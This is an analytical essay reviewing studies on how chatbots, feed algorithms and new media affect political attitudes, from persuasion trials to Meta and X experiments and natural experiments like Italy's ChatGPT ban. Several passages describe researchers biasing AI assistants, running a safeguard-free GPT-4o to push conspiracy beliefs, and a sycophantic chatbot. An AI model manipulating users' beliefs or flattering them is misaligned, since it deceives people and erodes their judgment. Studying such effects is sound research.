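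Writing tools may have a larger effect. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, later published in Science Advances, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about questions such as the death penalty or voting rights for felons while an AI assistant, which the researchers had biased towards one side, suggested how to finish their sentences. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant held attitudes closer to the AI's position. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the influence. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at roughly 0.5 points on a five-point scale and adds that warnings about bias barely reduced it. If that second-hand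 figure is right, the effect was about five times as large as that of the default history summaries. But the experiments measured the effect of a deliberately biased assistant and don't estimate how biased ordinary ones are.

Chatbots can also help people look things up. An AISI survey found that 13% of British voters had used them for election information. AISI also ran trials in which 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Participants came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, and the changes were almost identical with either tool, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive.

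The comparison with search makes this trial especially useful, because people who couldn't ask a chatbot about immigration policy would probably search the web. People who used chatbots ended up better informed than people who did nothing, but they knew about as much as people who searched. The trials didn't test whether years of asking chatbots would change which questions people think to ask.

### Why the polarization trials disagree

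Some trials have found that chatbots reduce polarization, and others have found no effect. The results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each chatbot was designed to do.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could moderate people's views. In the first experiment, 811 Americans stated their view on support for Ukraine on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant keeping support at its current level. Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, and the chatbot tried to move the others to it. Most people didn't change their answer, but the gap between liberals and conservatives shrank by 15%, from 1.86 to 1.58 points. The gap stayed the same in a control group that talked to a different chatbot.

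*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gave its chatbots no such goal. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic, such as taxes, voting rules or how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations changed people's views, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans changed by only +0.03 points on a ten-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

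| Trial | What the chatbot was to do | Comparison | Result right after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | Move people to the midpoint | Chatbot that validated people's views | Gap in positions down 15% | Effect still significant |
| Walter, immigration | Move people to the midpoint | Human persuaders; a written text | Positions closer to the midpoint, no clear difference between methods | No follow-up |
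| Hewitt and colleagues | Discuss a policy | Chat about travel | Partisan gap unchanged | No follow-up |
| *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* | Pose as a supporter of one party | Chatbot posing as an ally who agreed | Hostility down 3 to 5 points out of 100 | Nearly all gone |

In Walter's experiment, a persuasive chatbot was almost certain to reduce polarization, because every participant started away from the midpoint and the chatbot pulled them towards it. The same chatbot might have increased polarization if it had been instructed to pull people away from the midpoint. Hewitt and colleagues did not specify which way opinions should move. The average shifts in their trial resembled those in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies an issue and discusses it in small groups. Those polls had narrowed the partisan gap by 0.31 points,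 but the chatbots did not. One possible reason is that only the deliberative polls brought participants together with their opponents.

The spread of opinion in *DeliberationBench* rose by about 0.1 points between the two surveys. The rise wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group, so the trial is compatible with either no effect on the spread or a small increase.

The comparison groups also differ. Walter instructed his control chatbot to make people more confident in the opinion they already held, so it wasn't a neutral baseline, though the gap in that group didn't change. His second experiment, on immigration, had no untreated group. He again excluded people at the midpoint, and some of those who remained had presumably chosen an answer off the midpoint only by chance. Their second answers would tend to move back towards the middle without any treatment. The fall of roughly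 10% in this experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the result on Ukraine, and among people who talked to a human persuader the fall wasn't significant.

The trials also measured different kinds of polarization. Walter's Ukraine chatbot moved positions but did not make people feel warmer towards those who disagreed. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the 1,983 participants kept their positions but scored lower on partisan hostility after a chat with either a supposed opponent who agreed with them or a supposed ally who disagreed. In the second case, the score fell mainly because people felt colder towards their own side, rather than warmer towards their opponents.

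These trials don't support the idea that chatbots inherently polarize people or bring them together. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from trials in which the chatbot wasn't scripted to depolarize people. In those trials, Hewitt and colleagues found no change in the partisan gap, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together.

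### From one conversation to a country

Multiplying the effect found in a trial by the number of people who use chatbots misestimates the total effect, for several reasons. Some make the estimate too high and others make it too low.

Exposure in these trials was forced, in that the researchers decided that the conversation would happen, what it would be about and which side the chatbot would take. Participants in the British study could have stopped after two turns and still received their fee. They continued for seven on average, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting, but they had signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that, outside a survey, people will sustain the long, demanding political discussions with AI that persuade best.

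The people who tell pollsters they ask chatbots about politics are mostly using ordinary assistants. Very few seek out a chatbot that campaigns for a candidate. Multiplying the effect of a campaigning chatbot by the number of people who use ChatGPT for news therefore applies one product's effect to another product's users. The default history summaries are closer to what those users see, and their effect was much smaller.

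In the British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Walter resurveyed 70% of his participants after about 29 days, using a different researcher name so that they wouldn't connect the two surveys. The effect on views about Ukraine was still significant. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, almost none of the effects remained after four weeks or more. This may be because they were effects on feelings and perceptions rather than on people's own policy positions.

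A rough calculation for a campaigning chatbot combines these factors:

shift in the average = effect of a conversation × share of people exposed × share of the effect that persists

Lin and colleagues found an effect of 3.9 points out of 100 among likely Trump voters. If 10% of such voters had a conversation like this (an invented figure) and 40% of the effect lasted until election day (an assumption borrowed from the British study of other issues), their average would move by 3.9 × 0.10 × 0.40, or about 0.16 points.

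Only people close to indifference would switch their vote, so a 0.16-point shift in preferences is not the same as 0.16% of the vote. If preferences have a standard deviation of 40 points (another invented figure), the shift is 0.004 standard deviations, and by the sample-size rule a study would need about a million people per group to detect it. A trial can therefore easily detect the effect of a conversation even when the resulting change in the electorate is too small to detect.

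If one party can run a persuasive chatbot, its opponents can too, and the effects would partly cancel. If 60% of the conversations pushed voters one way, 40% pushed them the other way, and both kinds worked equally well, the net shift would be 0.03 points, a fifth of what it would be if every conversation pushed the same way.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. Afterwards, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for the theory that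 the AI had misled them, and had it rebut its own false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started.

That correction came at once and reached everyone, which wouldn't happen outside a laboratory. Cancellation also requires the messages to differ, so switching between the major chatbots won't cancel a slant if they all share it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues tested six models from six companies and found no reliable differences in how they changed people's views.

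A trial with two thousand strangers scattered across a country measures how a chatbot affects a person when almost nobody around them uses one. It doesn't measure interference, the effects that people have on one another when millions of them use chatbots. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) measured some of this interference directly. One person in a divisive online conversation was given an AI assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages, and the partner, who had no assistant, rated the conversation more highly. Neither person's policy positions changed.

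Effects that spread like this would shift the population more than the simple multiplication suggests, but some effects may not spread. When Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, conversations that argued against a conspiracy theory changed the posts a great deal, while those that argued for one had little effect. People who had come to believe something false were apparently not eager to share it. Interference can also reduce the persuader's effect if rival campaigns respond, or if people hear that chatbots are biased and start to discount what they say.

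### Whether small effects add up

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that fears about AI and persuasion are likely to prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that durably changing public opinion at scale will stay difficult. In their view, AI mostly reinforces what people already read and do.

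The trials have made some researchers less sure that minds are hard to change. David Rand, a senior author of both the Nature and the Science papers, told Scientific American that the findings go against this received wisdom. But the trials don't refute Nyhan and colleagues, because chatbots can have a large effect in conversations that researchers arrange and still have a small effect on the public.

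The argument that small effects accumulate rests more on slanted help with tasks such as looking up facts or writing. Karell, the senior author of the history study, told AlphaGalileo, in *AI's hidden bias*, that the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes a similar point about writing assistants: a biased model could shift a whole population's position if many people use it. The public's indifference to political news is less of an obstacle here, because a student can ask about the Seattle strike without following politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* also partly allows for this, since it lists among AI's greatest political effects the risk that states which control AI development will embed their preferred narratives in the technology.

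In the model of monthly pushes, how far effects compound depends on the share that people retain. If someone has one slanted conversation a month and retains 40% of the effect from each month to the next, the total levels off within half a year at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. In that case Nyhan and colleagues are nearly right, and a short trial already captures most of the total effect.

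But the fading might stop after the first month, leaving 40% of the effect permanently. Each earlier conversation would then contribute 0.4 of its original effect. After a year the total would be 1 + 11 × 0.4, or 5.4 times the effect of one conversation, and after five years it would be almost 25 times. Totals that large are hard to believe, since people would presumably stop responding to the same slant long before then, but even a tenth of that growth would matter.

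The trials with follow-ups can't distinguish these cases, because each gave people a single session and checked them once, about a month later. A second check at three months would help a great deal, because about 6% of the effect should be left by then if it keeps fading at the same rate, and 40% if the fading has stopped. Researchers would also have to give the same people several conversations to find out whether the tenth has as much effect as the first.

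## Randomised trials on live social media platforms

Trials of social media feeds come closer than the chatbot trials to measuring the effects of months of ordinary use. These feeds are the best-studied case of an AI system with suspected political effects. Facebook, X and similar platforms use machine-learning algorithms to pick the posts each person sees, largely by predicting what they will click on, like or share. Critics suspect that this favours hostile and sensational posts and so polarizes their readers.

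Feeds also suit trials better than chatbots do. Before platforms adopted these algorithms, they showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and researchers can still give some users this *chronological feed* as a comparison. The right comparison for a chatbot is much less obvious, since someone who can't ask one may search the web, ask a friend or drop the question. A platform can also change a user's feed without the user having to do anything, which largely avoids low take-up, and it can log every post the user sees.

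### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns both platforms, agreed to run several trials with outside academics. Meta paid for the research, but the academics had the final say over what they wrote. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, whom the project had asked to observe the collaboration. Wagner called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

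Andy Guess of Princeton University and colleagues published the trial of chronological feeds in *Science* in 2023. It included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the algorithmic feed.

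The chronological feed made a large difference to what people saw. Iyer reports that on Facebook, the share of content from sources with the user's own political leaning fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the opposing side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on the two platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube.

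Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in affective polarization, issue polarization, news knowledge or turnout.

The project's other feed trials had the same result. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitude measures. Another trial removed all reshared posts and also found no significant effect on polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a trial with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Researchers removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks before the election and detected no effect on polarization, participation or views of the candidates.

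Guess and colleagues could still have missed a small effect. If they had split 23,000 Facebook users evenly, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.037 sd, according to the sample-size rule. Earlier surveys of the same people would make the trial more sensitive, and unequal groups would make it less sensitive. So the result is good evidence against an effect of 0.1 sd over three months, but weak evidence against one of 0.02 sd.

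The project's academic leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said in UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* that they didn't know why attitudes had not changed. They suggested that a few months may have been too short or that the platforms may already have been around for too long, and noted that people also have other sources of information.

In the model of monthly pushes, the length of a trial could matter a lot. Suppose the algorithm had been polarizing people for years, adding 0.005 sd a month, with 95% of the accumulated effect carrying over each month, until the effect leveled off at 0.1 sd. People taken off the algorithm for three months would still have 0.086 sd of the effect. They would differ from people who stayed on it by only 0.014 sd, which a trial of this size would probably miss.

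### The emergency changes

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's algorithmic feed, but Meta changed the algorithm during the trial. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes affected the feed that the comparison group saw, and Guess and colleagues did not report them in their *Science* paper.

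To estimate how much the emergency changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on how often people viewed links from more than a thousand news outlets. From election day on 3 November until early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found that this share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that a considerable part of that difference may have come from the emergency changes, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

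A rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. The emergency changes could have affected about seven of the trial's thirteen weeks. If they lowered the untrustworthy share by 24% in those weeks, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been about 32% below that of the chronological feed, instead of 41%. Even if the changes had applied from the first day, its share would have been 22% lower.

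This calculation combines figures based on different measures. Guess and colleagues judged a post by whether its author had a record of misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also note that false claims about the election may have surged after the vote. If so, the changes achieved more than the 24% suggests, and the ordinary algorithm would compare less well.

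Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system in the comparison group might have produced different results. The emergency changes don't undo the random assignment, and both groups lived through the same election, so the trial remains a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Meta was running that autumn. But it is a poor guide to the algorithm's effects in an ordinary year. Bagchi and colleagues quote the *Science* paper as concluding that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of rising polarization, a claim that extends well beyond one autumn on Meta's platforms.

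The dispute is mostly about what people saw, but the emergency changes to the algorithm could also affect how the polarization result should be read. They probably widened the gap between the groups in exposure to untrustworthy content, and attitudes still didn't diverge, which makes the null result slightly more impressive. But if the ordinary algorithm polarizes people and the emergency version didn't, the trial would have missed that effect because it tested the emergency version.

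The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Researchers register their plans in advance so they can't change them to suit the results, but platforms have no similar constraint. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its algorithm while it knows researchers are watching.

Chatbots raise the same problem because developers update them often. Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o that an update can change how persuasive a model is, so a long trial of "ChatGPT" may test several different products. Researchers can avoid this by running the system themselves. Northwestern IPR's *detox for social media redesigning and diversifying feeds* did so on Bluesky, whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. It assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three custom algorithms for two months around the 2024 election.

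### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues to run a trial without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and then paid everyone to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

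About three-quarters of participants had started on the algorithmic feed and a quarter on the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could run two experiments at once. They moved some people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and others from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. In each experiment, the comparison group was the people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

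| Share of users who | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Consider the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 sd in a conservative direction. The effect of switching it off was not statistically distinguishable from zero (0.02 sd, also in a conservative direction), when it should have moved people about as far back. Lack of data doesn't explain this, because the group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times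 as large as the other.

Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. A study that measured only those outcomes, as many do, would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change within weeks, whereas opinions on a current event are more flexible. The shift seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents, which would widen the gap between the two sides, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

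The individual results for switching on are fairly weak evidence. They come from about 1,200 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.5-point shift runs from 0.8 to 10.2, so the true effects could be much smaller. The overall index is stronger evidence, because an estimate that large would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand.

The accounts people followed explain the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first hundred posts in some participants' feeds and found that X's algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but only 3% more liberal ones. It also showed 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had followed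 while using it, and the chronological feed consists of posts from those accounts.

In the model of monthly pushes, switching the algorithm on and switching it off produce equal and opposite differences over the same period, because either way one group gets the pushes and the other doesn't. The X trial contradicts this if users who started with the algorithm on are otherwise like those who started with it off. The obvious fix is to let past exposure create new pushes, since someone who follows twenty activists because of the algorithm will still hear from them every day after it is switched off.

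The two groups may not be alike, though. People had to opt in to the chronological feed, and those who did were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't rule out unmeasured ones. For example, people who like to control what they read might be more likely to choose a chronological feed and also react more strongly when they lose it.

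Even with that doubt, the trial weakens a common reading of the Facebook result. Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who had mostly used it for years. A null result from removing it doesn't show that introducing it was harmless, because its earlier effects could persist after removal.

A trial that paid regular chatbot users to stop for a month would have the same weakness, because participants would keep the beliefs and habits they had already formed, and perhaps the newsletters and podcasts a chatbot had recommended. Researchers can still run the more informative experiment, in which non-users start using chatbots, because about half of American adults did not use them in early 2026. That group is likely to shrink, and those who remain will be increasingly unusual, as users of X's chronological feed already were.

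### Feeds that researchers designed

The trials of chronological feeds compared two existing ways of ordering posts, but other researchers have written their own ranking algorithms to test whether a particular kind of post polarizes people. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered each user's X feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

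In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans completed the ten-day trial, seeing their normal feed for the first three days. In one experiment, the extension pushed polarizing posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added more of them. People who saw fewer became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder, each compared with a control group in the same experiment. Most participants noticed no change in their feed, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

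Both results barely reached significance. The confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which includes effects too small to care about. But if polarizing posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both give significant results in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 attempts, so the direction is much more certain than the size. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the trial ended, so they couldn't tell how long the change in warmth lasted. The effects on anger and sadness, which appeared in short surveys inside the feed, were no longer significant by then.

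In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer trial. They assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms. Each algorithm worked on Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously for up to six months around the 2024 election. One promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. Of the other three, one promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones, one promoted posts that should appeal to both parties, and one promoted posts that contradict political stereotypes.

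Across all five algorithms, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the long run, so the algorithms reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. The algorithms had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with opponents.

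By the sample-size rule, reliably detecting an effect of 0.027 sd takes about 21,500 people per group. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number considerably, but only 3,739 answered the final survey, so the estimated effect may well be too high. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, which is only somewhat reassuring because they shared one control group. If that group happened to become unusually hostile, all five algorithms would appear to help.

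These results don't necessarily conflict with the one from Facebook. Guess and colleagues could not reliably detect an effect as small as 0.027 sd. Their chronological feed also nearly halved uncivil content while increasing political and untrustworthy content. If the first change reduces hostility and the others increase it, the effects could roughly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues give a similar reason for targeting a specific kind of post.

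The designed feeds show that hostile posts can make people more hostile, and by how much, but not whether X's or Facebook's own algorithm does so. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* came closer to answering that by asking Twitter users how each post made them feel about their own political group and the opposing one. Posts chosen by the platform's algorithm left people with a better view of their own side and a worse view of the other than posts from a chronological feed did. These were reactions to single posts, and it is uncertain whether they last.

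### Leaving the platform altogether

Some researchers have paid people to deactivate their social media accounts. This cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm, so it avoids the problem that Gauthier and colleagues identified. Researchers who did this with Facebook in 2018 report that it reduced political polarization.

The largest deactivation trial was part of the Meta project. According to Iyer, it included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen group of them deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook lowered the net share of participants who reported voting for Trump, but the estimate missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The result is in the same direction as that of the X trial, but it is not strong evidence on its own.

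Deactivation also changes much more than people's politics. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a repeat of the experiment during France's 2022 presidential election. When the results were combined with those of earlier trials, leaving Facebook raised well-being by an estimated 0.05 standard deviations. Leaving also reduced people's knowledge of politics. Deactivation removes friends' updates, local groups, news links and advertisements all at once, so if people's views change, the experiment can't show whether the algorithm or one of these other losses was responsible.

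### Treated people in an untreated society

Each of these trials changed what only a tiny fraction of a platform's users saw. The friends of those people, the journalists they read and the politicians they follow kept the usual algorithm. A simple equation separates what such a trial measures from what a change for everyone would do:

change in a person's views = a × (1 if their own feed changes, otherwise 0) + b × (share of other people whose feeds change)

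In a trial, almost no one else's feed changes for either group, so the difference between the groups is the effect of changing a person's own feed. If the platform changed the feed for everyone, the total effect would also include the effect on each person of changes to other people's feeds. The trial provides no information about this second effect, and a larger sample would only measure the first more precisely.

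There are good reasons to expect b to matter. According to Iyer, Guess and colleagues themselves pointed out that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. If an algorithm shows those friends more angry posts and they share them, the posts also reach the treated group.

Another reason is that people who write for an audience adapt to the algorithm. If outrage gets the most readers, politicians and publishers will produce more of it, and even people with a chronological feed will see more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* calls this a "general equilibrium" effect, a term from economics for what happens after everyone has adjusted to a change, and points out that the Facebook trial left it out.

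Stray and colleagues expect b to strengthen the effect. If a platform rewarded constructive posts for all its users, its most popular authors would have a reason to write more of them, and less polarized readers would share less polarizing material. Their extension also worked only in desktop browsers, while most people read social media on their phones, so the treatment reached only part of each person's feed. They therefore think a platform could reduce polarization by more than 0.027 sd. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Authors might also learn which phrases the algorithm classes as constructive and add them to the same attacks.

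*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that randomised trials suit outcomes that belong to separate individuals and are badly suited to outcomes of a whole society, such as polarization. This seems right about trials that assign individuals, but those trials are still useful. If a is clearly different from zero, people do respond to what the algorithm shows them, which is worth knowing before speculating about a whole country. However, finding that a is zero doesn't rule out a large b.

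For chatbots, b might include effects on people who have never used one. These people might read a newspaper whose reporters all research their stories with the same model, or listen to a politician who gets the same talking points from that model as everyone else.

To estimate b, researchers have to vary how many people around a person are exposed. A platform could do this by changing the feed for some whole towns or circles of friends but not others, though each town or circle would then count as roughly one observation. For entire countries, researchers mostly have to wait for a ban, an outage or a launch that reaches some places before others.

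## Natural experiments: bans, outages and staggered launches

A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researcher's control, such as a ban or a staggered launch, that exposes some people and not others almost at random. Such an event can affect a whole town or country at once, so the estimate can include the effects people have on one another, which the feed trials missed. But because exposure isn't actually randomized, the places that got a technology first may differ from the rest, and researchers have to account for those differences.

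### Difference-in-differences

The usual method is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, a chatbot launches in one region but not in its neighbour, and surveys measure hostility towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the chatbot | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| Region without it | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| Difference | 8 | 10 | **+2** |

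Difference-in-differences compares the change in hostility in the two regions. Hostility rose by 6 points in the region with the chatbot and by 4 in the region without it. Researchers assume that it would have risen by 4 points in both regions without the chatbot, so they attribute the remaining 2 points to the chatbot. This corrects for everything else that happened in those years, which is included in the 6-point rise, and for the 8 points by which the regions already differed, which are included in the 10-point gap after the launch.

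The comparison works only if the two regions would have moved in parallel without the chatbot, though they can start at different levels. If the chatbot had no effect but a bitter local election added 2 points in the first region, the method would still give an estimated effect of 2 points. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns what would have happened without the chatbot. Researchers usually check whether the regions moved together in earlier years. If they did, that is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an election in the same month as the launch.

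When no single place makes a good comparison, researchers can use the *synthetic control* method, which compares the exposed country with a weighted mix of places, say 60% France, 30% Spain and 10% Austria. They choose the weights so that the mix closely tracks the exposed country before the event. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. To judge whether the gap is unusually large, they can repeat the procedure for countries where nothing happened. The method needs a long record from before the event, and researchers can still mistake another shock in the exposed country for the effect.

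### What staggered launches revealed about older media

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges a few at a time, enforcing this by requiring a college email address. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They estimate that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. By their calculation, that is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%.

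More selective colleges got Facebook earlier, and students at the first colleges to get it already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences removes fixed gaps like this one, but not diverging trends. Braghieri and colleagues therefore also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had used Facebook for different lengths of time. The harm grew with exposure, at least over the first two and a half years.

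When a launch is staggered, an effect that grows over time can bias the estimate, because the simplest version of the method uses early colleges as a comparison for late ones. Suppose Facebook worsens mental health by 0.05 sd in the first semester and by another 0.05 sd in the second. When a late college gets Facebook, its students get worse by 0.05 sd, but so do students at a college in its second semester with Facebook, so the estimated effect is zero. Braghieri and colleagues got similar results with newer estimators designed to avoid this bias. Anyone looking for a slowly accumulating effect of chatbots would need these estimators too.

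By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a Facebook profile, so non-users hardly diluted the estimated effect. Because most of a student's classmates joined at about the same time, the estimate includes the effect of other people's use as well as the student's own (a and b together in the equation from the feed trials), as long as the influence stays within a college.

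*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse the web freely on their phones. It used Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained coverage over the decade, and this lowered confidence in the national government by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%.

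Governments and phone companies don't build networks at random, so Guriev and colleagues ran several checks. Future 3G coverage did not predict current approval of the government, as it would have if approval had already been falling in the places that got 3G next. The older 2G networks, which carried text messages but very little internet, did not lower approval. 3G also did not change confidence in the local police, whom people can judge without going online. Frequent lightning strikes make networks more expensive to run, so 3G spread more slowly in stormy regions for reasons that presumably have little to do with politics. When Guriev and colleagues used only the differences in coverage that lightning predicted, they reached the same conclusion.

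The study covered enough countries to also investigate whether the loss of trust was warranted. 3G lowered approval of the government only where the government did not censor the internet, and it raised approval in the least corrupt countries. Real corruption scandals increased perceived corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. So at least part of the loss of trust came from people learning something true about their governments.

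The Fox News study detected an effect about as small as the ones people worry about with chatbots. Between October 1996 and November 2000, the conservative channel reached cable viewers in 20% of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan analysed election results from 9,256 towns and found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in presidential elections where the channel had arrived. In the bell-curve model of a close election, this means the average voter moved by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. Ordinary polls could not have detected such a small shift, but official results include every vote, and most local variation averages out across thousands of towns.

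The effect on each viewer is much less certain. According to the study's abstract, quoted on the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's website, Fox News convinced between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one measures the audience.

All three studies depended on a gradual rollout. Facebook took two and a half years to open to everyone, Fox News had reached only a fifth of towns after four years, and Guriev and colleagues followed the spread of 3G for a decade. In the meantime, hundreds or thousands of separate places did not yet have access and could serve as comparisons.

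### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best-known natural experiment involving ChatGPT is its four-week suspension in Italy. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after making changes to satisfy the authority. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain that the suspension interested researchers because the authority acted without warning and to protect privacy, not in response to ChatGPT's effects on the economy.

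Much of the research looked at programmers, because the code-hosting site GitHub publicly records what they do and when. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023) covered over 8,000 GitHub users, about 1,800 of them in Italy. According to the abstract, Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered.

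That figure describes only the chance that a developer who listed a company or other organisation on their profile published a release, meaning a finished version of a program for others to download. The chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from a base of 2.4%, or about half, but the margin of error is wide and the true fall could have been anything from about 10% to about 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures in each of two groups, and the other seven comparisons for those days showed no significant change. With eight independent tests and no real effect, at least one would be significant about a third of the time.

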